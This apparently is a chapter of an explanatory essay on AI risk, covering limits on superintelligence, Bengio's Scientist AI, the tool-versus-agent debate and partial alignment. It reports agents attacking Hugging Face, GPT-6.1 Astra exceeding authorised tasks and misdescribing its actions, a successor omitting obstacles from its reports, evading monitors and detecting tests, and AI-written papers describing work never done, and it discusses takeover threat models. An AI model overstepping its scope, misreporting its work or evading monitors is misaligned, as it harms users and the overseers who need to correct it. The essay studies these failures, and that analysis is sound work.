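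People who know the incident well disagree about how much time is left. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. Mother Jones quotes her as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In November, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Both figures are personal judgements, and nobody can work out the probability of a takeover from one incident that people managed to stop.

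### Limits that bind any intelligence

Some limits apply to AIs however fast, numerous or clever they are. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the laws of physics, the speed of physical processes, missing information, and problems that take too much computation or have no solution.

The physical limits on computing are mostly too far from current technology to protect anyone. According to Landauer's principle, a computer at room temperature has to use at least 3 × 10^−21 joules to erase one bit of information, and today's chips use thousands of times more than this minimum. The speed of light matters sooner. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, which would feel like 11 minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. Copies of such a mind on different continents would coordinate more like people who write to each other than people in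 the same room.

Some problems grow too quickly for any computer to solve by trying every possibility. A delivery driver can visit 20 addresses in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A computer that checks a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all, and about 490 million years for 25 addresses. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits usually describe the worst case. Delivery companies find nearly perfect routes within seconds because they use better methods and don't insist on the best one.

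Logic also limits what an AI can do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. People who want to control an AI face the same kind of limit, since no general test can predict what every possible program will do. They can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones designed to be easy to check.

Missing information is a more practical limit, particularly in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow into large ones. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, it is about 1,000 times larger after 20 days. To forecast 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, an AI would need measurements about 1,000 times as precise, and another 20 days would require another factor of 1,000. Real weather is harder to predict than this example suggests, because errors in small eddies grow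 faster than errors in large storms. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

Economies and societies may be similarly hard to predict, so a superintelligence probably couldn't plan the next ten years of world politics in detail, but it might not have to. A cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble without predicting them all. An AI that reacts quickly could steer events in the same way, and would need to know only whether they were moving in the right direction.

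An AI also has to wait for experiments, such as a five-year drug trial, unless someone already understands the system being studied well enough to simulate it.

Finally, an AI needs resources to act on what it knows. Chips, electricity, laboratories and raw materials mostly belong to people, so an AI has to buy them, take them or persuade somebody to provide them. Large physical projects such as Oak Ridge take time and are hard to hide, so people have a chance to notice and object. That chance is much smaller if the AI needs only computers that are already running. Genewein and colleagues accept that the known limits rarely show whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

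## A very capable AI with limited agency

An AI that can only answer questions cannot buy chips or break into a computer, however clever it is. Some researchers therefore want to limit an AI's agency without limiting its intelligence. The most detailed plan of this kind is the "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goals.

### The parts of agency

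Developers can limit each part of an AI's agency separately: its lasting goals, long plans, initiative and power to act. They can erase its memory after every conversation, so that it carries no goal into the next one, and stop it from planning more than an hour ahead. They can also have it start work only when a person asks, and give it no tools except a screen to write on.

| | Question-answering system | Agent with one bounded task | Agent that runs a company |
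|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting goals | none after the answer | until the task is done | for years |
| Length of plans | one answer | hours or days | years |
| Initiative | none | chooses the steps | chooses the tasks too |
| Power to act | writes text | uses the tools for the task | spends money, hires people, signs contracts |

The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem had a bounded task, because people chose the problem and the work ended with a proof. But a bounded task doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, only had to pass a test. Limits on memory can also fail, because an AI that forgets everything each hour can continue an old plan if it finds notes it left for itself.

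The company's agent would not need a body. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so restricting an AI to the internet would not limit it much.

It isn't always obvious which system to classify. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) discusses a definition under which a thermostat is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. Whether it meets the definition depends on where people draw the boundary and what they count as the goal. The boundary also matters for a chatbot. By itself, a chatbot only answers questions, but a programmer can write a short program that prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer and reports back. The chatbot and the program together are an agent, even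 though the chatbot hasn't changed.

### A world model and an inference machine

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and twelve co-authors proposed the Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories about what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

The world model keeps many theories at once and gives each a weight. A theory gets more weight if it is short and if it makes the observed data likely:

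weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × chance of the data if the theory is true

A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another theory starts with about a thousandth of the shorter theory's weight. It reaches equal weight only if it makes the data about a thousand times as likely as the shorter theory does.

The inference machine then averages over the theories, with the weights scaled to add up to 1:

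probability of an answer = sum of (weight of each theory × probability of the answer under that theory)

Suppose three theories about a new drug have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chance that a high dose damages the liver is 1% under the first, 5% under the second and 90% under the third. The weighted average is about 11%. An AI that relied only on the theory with the highest weight would report 1%, and a doctor might then prescribe the high dose. The aim is calibrated probabilities, which means that events given an 11% probability happen about 11% of the time.

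Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues want to train it partly on examples generated by the world model. They compare this with the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page, although playing well takes a large neural network. A program can learn Go by playing many games against itself under those rules.

The comparison makes the plan look easier than it is, because people already knew the rules of Go, while the Scientist AI would have to discover the rules of the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally done less well when an AI has to learn its world model. Researchers have so far tried the proposed methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

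The training data would also differ from a chatbot's. A language model learns to continue text, so if it often reads that the Earth is flat, it will tend to write that too. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop the idea, describes a way to avoid this in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Its researchers would enter measurements, the output of computer code and proven mathematics as facts, and everything else as a record of who said what, and when. If the system then read a million new web pages claiming the Earth is flat, it would learn only about the people who wrote them.

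### Why it should not seek power

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help it succeed. An AI that doesn't prefer any outcome to another has no such reason. Bengio and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that estimates whether a mole is cancerous has no preference if it learns only to match the evidence, but it gains one if its developers give cancer double weight, as a cautious doctor might want.

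Each question put to the Scientist AI has one correct probability, given the theories and the data. An AI that gives that probability cannot choose a different answer for its effect on people.

But sometimes more than one answer would be accurate. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. A forecaster that can only publish numbers may have a similar choice. If it gives a bank a 10% chance of failing, customers stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it says 80%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 80%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a forecaster with a hidden preference could pick the one it liked.

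LawZero has two responses to this. First, during training, the system would never get feedback that depends on what its forecasts caused, so it couldn't learn to prefer one result. Second, the trainers would also ask conditional questions that each have a single answer, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the forecast is 10%, and how likely if it is 80%. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say in *The Scientist AI* that making sure the system answers such questions accurately is still an open problem.

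A real network will also only approximate the correct probabilities, and its errors might serve a hidden goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this is very unlikely. To do serious damage, the system would have to understate the danger in many separate answers in a coordinated way. A randomly initialised network almost never starts with such a pattern, and nothing in the training rewards it.

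The argument is strongest if the errors are independent. If a harmful plan needs 20 answers that are each wrong in a way that helps the plan, and each has a 10% chance of that, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10^20. But one bad theory could distort all 20 answers at once, even if the AI has no hidden goal. The mathematical result assumes conditions that rule out enough of these correlated errors, and experiments are still needed to test whether those conditions hold for a large network.

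### What LawZero has produced

LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its main results so far are designs and theory. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the mathematical argument on 2 July 2026. In late November, LawZero's research page listed several papers but no finished Scientist AI.

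The page includes an experiment on existing language models, not on the Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently afterwards, which is a reason to want a system with nothing to hide.

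The design has also grown since 2025. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a generator that suggests ideas and arguments, and an estimator that judges how likely they are to be true. The generator can be creative or even misleading because the estimator checks its suggestions, so only the estimator has to be neutral.

People could still misuse a neutral system. It would be as accurate about poisons as about medicines, and LawZero admits that the system would have no moral concerns of its own. The planned safeguard is to have the system estimate the harm each answer could do. Suppose a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the correct answer is a 55% probability. Before releasing that number, the system estimates the chance that somebody gets hurt if it answers and the chance if it doesn't. If answering adds too much risk, it withholds the number. The designers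 still have to decide what counts as harm and how much added risk is acceptable.

### The older argument about tools

Much of the debate about such systems goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it doesn't try to make anything happen. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that a much more powerful AI could work the same way, by showing people a plan and its likely results. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, conceded that it had not written clearly about this point.

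Yudkowsky answered a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he called such systems "planning Oracles". He argued that Google Maps is safe partly because everybody knows what makes a route good. Drivers want a short journey, and they can see the time on the screen. A plan to cure cancer might have thousands of steps and many side effects. To judge which plans are good and which side effects are worth mentioning, the program would need to know almost as much about human values as an agent would. If it also chose its explanations by how well users received them, it would be learning to manipulate people.

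Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had picked out the most dangerous kind of tool and ignored the rest. His argument does apply best to a program that searches for the best plan by itself. A Scientist AI can estimate the results of a plan somebody else proposes without information about which results people like. But people would then have to ask about every side effect that matters to them, including ones they haven't thought of.

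Eric Drexler took the idea of tools further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any single system needing lasting goals of its own.

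A collection of bounded services can still behave like an agent. In a company, one department buys parts, another sets prices and a third hires staff. None has to think about the company's future, but together they keep it in business and growing. Whether Drexler's services would be safer than an agent therefore depends on who connects them and for what purpose. His arrangement does give people more to inspect, because they can see what one service passes to the next. LawZero similarly wants to put any agency its system needs into separate code that people can read.

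### Whether advice alone can do harm

An AI that only gives advice can still do harm through the people who follow it. If a city asks how to end its traffic jams, the AI may correctly answer that a $500 daily toll would work. The city would see the problem with that plan, but it might follow a plan whose drawbacks only the AI understood.

A well-calibrated adviser partly helps people who can't judge a plan themselves. They can ask how likely the plan is to make anybody ill, or to bankrupt the city, and get a useful number even if they can't follow the reasoning. They then have to judge only whether the adviser's numbers are reliable. This is easy for common events, because about ten of every 1,000 events that it considers 1% likely should happen.

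Estimates of rare disasters are much harder to check. Suppose the adviser says that each of its plans has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, but the true figure is one in 100,000. People would have to carry out about 300,000 plans to see three disasters. They would instead have to trust that an adviser who is right about ordinary risks is also right about extreme ones.

Today's AI systems are far from this standard. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine of them 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and chemistry, and got 135 papers. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that about 114 of the papers failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because the AI described work it hadn't done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the AI's own logs. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, checked all the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed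 with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The tasks were bounded and the AIs produced only papers, but someone who relied on those papers without seeing the logs could have been badly misled.

### Whether competition removes the limit

Even if a tool AI is safe, its owner may want to turn it into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that an agent is more useful because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also argued that an agent can become more intelligent because it can choose what to look up, which experiments to run and what to practise.

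The first reason is that waiting for human approval slows an AI down. Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps in a row, an AI needs a second for each, and a person needs a minute to approve it. An agent that acts without approval finishes in about 17 minutes, while a tool that waits for approval at every step takes about 17 hours, or 61 times as long. An AI that thinks ten times faster would cut the agent's time to under two minutes but would save the supervised tool only 15 minutes. As AI gets faster, supervision takes up nearly all of the time, so companies have more to gain from dropping it. In stock trading, where a millisecond can decide who gets the best price, a program that only advises a human trader can't compete.

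Karnofsky and Gwern both turned out to be partly right. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 had broad abilities and little agency, much as Karnofsky had imagined. Companies then began turning them into agents. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents by mid-2025 to create virtual employees. Bengio calls the supposed need for agents a false choice, but according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he accepts that most leading companies still pursue them because they promise quick profits and lower costs.

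A Scientist AI would face this pressure too. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next and carrying out each answer. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing such misuse will take laws and treaties as well as technical safeguards. They think governments would agree on limits more easily if they could get most of the benefits of AI without agents.

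Rules can keep a limit in place even when removing it would save money. Autopilots can fly an airliner for most of its journey, but regulators still require two pilots. Such rules are easier to enforce for aircraft, which governments can inspect at airports, than for software that anyone with enough computers can run. A rival country might also refuse to adopt them.

Bengio's other proposal assumes that companies will build agents. A Scientist AI would check each action an agent proposes and block any that are too likely to cause harm. The agent would no longer have to wait for a person, so its owner would have less reason to remove the check. Bengio says the checking system has to be at least as smart as the agent. If it also takes as much computing power, checking would roughly double the cost of running the agent, which is much less of a handicap than working 61 times more slowly.

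The risk permitted for each action would have to be tiny. Even with a limit of one in a million, agents that take ten million actions a day could cause about ten serious harms a day.

### A brilliant adviser and a fast organisation

Limited agency only slightly reduces the value of an AI whose advantage is the quality of its ideas. A researcher could ask it how to make a better battery, then build the battery without its help. An adviser with an IQ of 300 would be nearly as valuable if it forgot every conversation and spoke only when asked.

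People would still have trouble judging the AI's advice, but without goals it would have no motive to deceive them. This makes its errors easier to find. People can rephrase a question, or ask several AIs trained on different data, and look for disagreements. A deceptive AI would try to keep its answers consistent. The method still fails when all the AIs share a mistake.

A fast organisation needs much more agency, because it has to divide up the work, assign tasks, notice problems and remember the plan from one day to the next. Suppose an AI version of the Manhattan Project could do its thinking in a week but had to make 2,000 major decisions. If a person took half an hour over each, the decisions would take 1,000 hours. Twenty-five people could make them in a 40-hour week if the decisions were independent. If each decision depended on the one before, they would take about six weeks, even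 with people working in shifts around the clock.

People could save most of that time by letting the organisation plan and delegate freely but limiting it in other ways. They could choose the project themselves, as OpenAI's staff did in the Navier–Stokes run, approve only the decisions that use new money or equipment, and shut everything down when the project ends.

Shutting the organisation down may be the hardest of these limits to keep. By the time an organisation of AIs finishes a project, it has learned how to work on problems of that kind, so its owners will want to give it the next one. If they keep doing this, an agent with a bounded task gradually becomes one that runs a company.

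## A very capable AI that is partly aligned

Giving an agent a bounded task limits what it does only if it stays within that task. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its tasks in internal tests. It got better at finishing difficult jobs, but it sometimes went further than users had authorised and then misdescribed what it had done.

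An AI is partly aligned if it does what people want on most tasks but not all. It can also be partly aligned if it does not recognize some of the things people value, or if it cares about people, but so little that its other aims nearly always come first. Extra capability affects each case differently.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had looked very good at staying within limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for public use, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, including the mix of data and how it graded the model's work.

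A model that scores 0% could still overstep, because a test can miss a rare fault. A company that plans to run the model millions of times would need a very large number of tests that resemble the work its customers do.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests. It also tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying in scope or telling users what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

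The same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. An agent that can't open a file might helpfully look for another copy, or it might overstep by using somebody else's password. Training that rewards persistence can easily encourage both. OpenAI said it would investigate what had gone wrong.

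OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access.

thezvi's blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main findings of the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For example, an agent might report that a program is finished without mentioning that one part never ran. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its working notes, and it showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested.

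thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow over time, and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The system card doesn't prove this, but a model that recognises tests does make a good score less reassuring. A driver who keeps to the speed limit whenever a police car is in view may have a spotless record and still be a dangerous driver.

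### Ten thousand agents with a small fault

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents on a project, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping its limits. On average, ten will overstep, but the risk depends heavily on whether they do so for separate reasons.

If the faults are independent, there will usually be between four and 17 oversteppers. The chance that at least one agent oversteps is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995%

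The other 9,990 or so agents are still behaving well, and some may notice the overstepping. If five agents see each overstepper's work, and each has an even chance of reporting it, about 97% of oversteppers get reported. But with ten oversteppers, there is about a 27% chance that at least one goes unreported.

Now suppose all the copies share one fault, so that either all of them overstep or none do. The average number that overstep is still ten, but there is a 99.9% chance that none do and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 do, which would leave no well-behaved agents to report the problem.

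Which is worse depends on how many agents it takes to do the harm.

| Agents needed to cause the harm | Chance if faults are independent | Chance if all share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 50 | practically zero | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

One agent is enough to publish a secret, delete the only copy of a database or send a large payment to the wrong account. Independent faults are far more dangerous for harms like these, and the company would need to cut each agent's failure rate to about one in a million to keep the total risk at 1%. Requiring two agents to approve any step that can't be undone would probably work better. If their faults are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a single agent.

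Seizing control of a company's whole network, or falsifying every record of a project, might take thousands of agents. That many agents can go wrong at once if they share a fault, but almost never will if their faults are independent. Requiring a second agent to approve each action doesn't help if both agents have the same fault.

OpenAI's account of self-improvement risks, which thezvi quotes, includes a case in which an independent fault could become a shared one. A model that helps with AI research could alter the results of a safety test or generate unsuitable training data. The change might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but later models would depend on it. A single agent could do this, and its mistake could reach every copy of the next model.

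Copies of one AI model have the same trained network, so they probably share most of their faults, but they don't all fail together when their tasks differ. Suppose every copy oversteps whenever its task is impossible, and 1 task in 1,000 is impossible. Their failures look independent as long as their tasks are unrelated, but if a manager gives them all the same impossible task, they all overstep. This may be part of why so many agents joined in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI had set unsolvable tasks by mistake. A failure rate measured on varied tasks can therefore be a poor guide to how many agents will fail when they all face the same problem.

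A company can check for this kind of fault with little effort by giving a new task to one agent before giving it to 10,000. If every copy reacts to the task in the same way, the company will see the problem in the first one. The trial is almost useless for finding rare, random faults, and it can fail if the copies behave differently once they can talk to each other.

### An aim that leaves something out

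An AI can also do exactly what its aim requires and still be only partly aligned, if the aim omits something people value. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

In their model, L numbers describe the world, one for each thing that people value. People are better off when any of these numbers rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so at some point the AI can raise one number only by lowering another. The AI gets a proxy, a stand-in for what people want, which depends on only J of the L numbers, where J is smaller than L. It then keeps raising the proxy's value in small steps.

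Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles down, it settles at a point where everything the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. As long as any omitted good is above its minimum, the AI has no reason to stop, because it can reduce that good a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

Suppose an AI divides 100 units of a hospital's budget among operations, short waiting times, rest for the staff and time to comfort patients. The proxy includes only the first two. The value of each is the square root of the units spent on it, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The hospital is badly run at the start, with too few operations and long waits.

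| Units for each counted good | Units for each omitted good | Proxy score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 49 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works well, because the hospital needed more operations and shorter waits. People benefit until the budget is evenly split. After that, the score keeps rising while the value to people falls. The last step raises the score by 1% and lowers the value to people by 12%. An AI too weak to find the last few savings would have done less harm, so the same flawed aim is more dangerous in a more capable AI.

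GPT-6.1 Astra may be a mild example. If its training gave plenty of credit for finishing tasks and too little for asking permission, it would have learned to ask less often. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation, and the behaviour could have other causes.

The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that everything people value uses up resources that could go to something else. Tired surgeons make mistakes, so a hospital AI that cares only about successful operations would still let them sleep, though only as much as the operations require. In practice, many values left out of an AI's goal have some protection of this kind, but it lasts only until the AI has a better option. Once the AI can replace the surgeons with machines, it no longer has a reason to care whether they sleep. A more capable AI finds more substitutes, so it has fewer reasons to look after things it doesn't value.

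Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two remedies. One is to have the AI leave the omitted goods as they are. In the hospital example, this prevents the loss but also the gain, because the whole budget is already in use and the hospital can fund extra operations only by cutting something else. Someone also has to specify which goods the AI should leave alone, which is difficult if they were omitted because nobody had thought of them.

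The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy as the work goes on. If the hospital's managers notice when the split is even and add rest and comfort to the aim, they keep all of the gain. To do this, they need accurate reports and enough time to read them. An AI that leaves out known obstacles makes the reports less accurate, and a very fast AI leaves the managers less time. If the AI runs at 10,000 times human speed and a manager revises the aim once a week, it has about 190 subjective years between revisions.

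### How much one missing value costs

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made an informal argument of the same kind in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable copy of human values would contain almost nothing of worth. In his best-known example, which is about boredom, an AI shares nearly all human values but doesn't mind repetition. It might find the best experience it can and replay it for ever, because anything else would be worse. In another, the AI has every human value except that it doesn't care whether anybody is conscious. It could build a busy, inventive civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

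This goes further than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which shows that omitted values fall to their minimum. How much people lose depends on how their values combine. In the hospital example the values are added, so the result is 29% below the best possible when two of the four are lost entirely. If the values were multiplied instead, a zero for any one of them would make the total zero. Consciousness plausibly works like that, since friendship or music would mean little to people if nobody experienced them. But many other values could be lost without affecting the rest. A world without chess, for example, would be only slightly worse.

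Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one value whose absence would be fatal, not that this is true of every value. His argument is convincing for the few values on which the others depend. It assumes an AI that pursues its aim as far as it possibly can. People who differ about boredom or beauty live together well enough, partly because none of them has the power to arrange everything around one preference.

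Katja Grace objected in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that AI may learn human values more accurately than the case for AI risk assumes. Nobody could write down a full description of a human face, and a program that followed an incomplete one might leave out the nose. But programs that learn from photographs generate convincing faces. AI may be able to learn values in a similar way, and language models do seem to have learned a great deal about what people care about.

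Her argument makes a crude omission less likely, but it doesn't show that an AI will act on everything it knows. A model can describe boredom perfectly and still do nothing to avoid repetition. Developers can also check a generated face by looking at it, but they have no equally quick way to check an AI's aims. An image that scores extremely well on a learned measure of "faceness" can look nothing like a person, because searching for high scores finds the measure's mistakes. A learned measure of human values could fail in the same way if a very capable AI sought high scores far beyond the examples the measure was trained on.

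### A small weight on people

In the remaining case the AI leaves nothing out. It wants what people want for themselves, but it wants something else much more. Suppose it divides 100 units of resources, with a units for its own aim and b for people, and chooses the split that gives the highest value of:

log a + w log b, where a + b = 100

Here w is the weight the AI puts on people. At the best split, moving a little from one side to the other gains nothing, so 1/a = w/b. This gives b = 100w / (1 + w). With w = 0.01, people get 0.99 of the 100 units.

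This result depends heavily on the logarithm. It makes the AI value the first small amount of resources people get extremely highly, so the AI never leaves them with nothing, however small w is. Other formulas with the same weight give very different results.

| What the AI maximises | People's share of 100 units |
|---|---|
| log a + 0.01 log b | 0.99 |
| √a + 0.01 √b | 0.01 |
| a + 0.01 b | 0 |

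In the last row, every unit is worth 100 times more to the AI when it goes to its own aim, so it gives none away. Whether an AI that "cares about people a little" gives them anything therefore depends partly on whether its interest in its own aim tapers off as it gets richer.

Whether a 1% share would be enough for people depends on the total. One per cent of today's food production would feed only about 80 million of the world's eight billion people. But if the AI multiplied the world's resources by 100, the same 1% would equal everything people have now. An AI that cares slightly about people is therefore much more dangerous while it shares one planet with them than it would be after spreading to others. Even then, people would live comfortably only at the AI's discretion, and many would consider that a great loss.

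An AI with the resources of the solar system would need a very small share of them to keep humanity alive. The Earth catches only about 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Under the logarithmic formula, a weight of about 1 in 2.2 billion would be enough for the AI to leave people that share. Under the square-root formula, the weight would have to be about 1 in 47,000.

### Whether slight care would spare people

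Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that an AI would kill people as a side effect of using the Earth's resources, or to stop them from building a rival. In a 2023 discussion of the essay, Paul Christiano, a researcher who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, replied that an AI could keep people alive by giving even a trillionth of its resources to respecting the wishes of existing, weaker beings. He thought it a mistake to predict that an AI would be completely indifferent, because people show at least that much concern for other creatures and an AI they train may well pick up a trace of it.

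In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, so he thought a takeover would kill most people about half the time. Leaving people the sunlight they need would take little from an AI, but during the takeover itself, billions of people who might fight back or build another AI could set it back far more.

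Soares replied in the same discussion and in a further essay, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He thinks humans are kind because our ancestors lived in small groups and depended on each other. An AI has a different history, so it needn't end up with even a little kindness. Christiano could answer that most AIs learn from human writing, which is full of kindness, but an AI could learn to describe a feeling without having it.

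Soares's other reply seems stronger. An AI might care slightly about something close to people without caring about what people want. It might prefer altered humans who are easier to please, or decide to direct its kindness to the many other minds it could create with the same resources. Our ancestors similarly liked some wolves enough to keep them, and later generations bred the wolves' descendants into pugs. Christiano accepted that an AI could care about people in a way that conflicts with their wishes, so the two disagree less about this than about whether AIs would be indifferent.

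The size of the weight is therefore only part of the problem. A trillionth of an AI's resources may be plenty, but the AI has to spend it on what people want. If the AI leaves out something they want, the share is misspent as the hospital's budget was, and the omission matters more because the share is all that people have.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky attacked the argument that an AI would spare people because it would give up so little by doing so. He wrote that the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and that $77 is about the same fraction of that as the Earth's share of sunlight. Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would spare people merely because it has a lot, but a weaker one to Christiano, who assumed that the AI cares a little.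 Few billionaires would let somebody die to save $77 if they knew about it and nobody else was asking.

### One strong optimiser or many flawed members

When a single AI pursues an aim that leaves out something important, the omission does more harm if the AI thinks better. A better planner finds savings that a weaker one would miss, and it finds substitutes for what people provide, which removes its last practical reasons to protect them. Thinking faster mostly brings the same result sooner, which leaves people fewer chances to revise the aim. If the aim gives people a small weight, extra ability can help them as well as harm them. An AI that gives people a fixed 1% of its wealth gives them more as it gets richer, provided they survive until then.

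An organisation can correct itself if its members have different faults. Suppose people value ten things, each member is blind to one of them at random, and any member may object to a plan. With five members, the chance that all are blind to the same value is 1 in 10,000, so somebody can nearly always see what a plan leaves out. Five copies of one member are all blind to the same value, so none of them objects when a plan neglects it. A company could get some of the benefit of having different members by using models from different developers, though these are trained on much the same text and may share more blind spots than their developers expect.

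The mix of agents in an organisation also changes. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 ignores its limits and therefore finishes more jobs. If the owner copies successful agents, and the number that ignore their limits doubles each month relative to the rest, then after ten months there would be 1,024 of them for every 999 others. Just over half of the agents would then ignore their limits, although no individual agent had changed. Owners can prevent this by checking how an agent succeeded before they copy it, but that means rejecting some of the agents with the best results, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

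The effect of a small amount of care also depends on how it is spread among the agents. If each of 10,000 agents gives people's interests 1% of the weight in its decisions, all of them may go along with a plan that harms people, because the harm never outweighs their other aims. If instead 100 of the agents care only about people and the rest don't care about them at all, the 100 would lose any vote. But one of the 100 could warn people before the plan went ahead, if people had left it a way to contact them.
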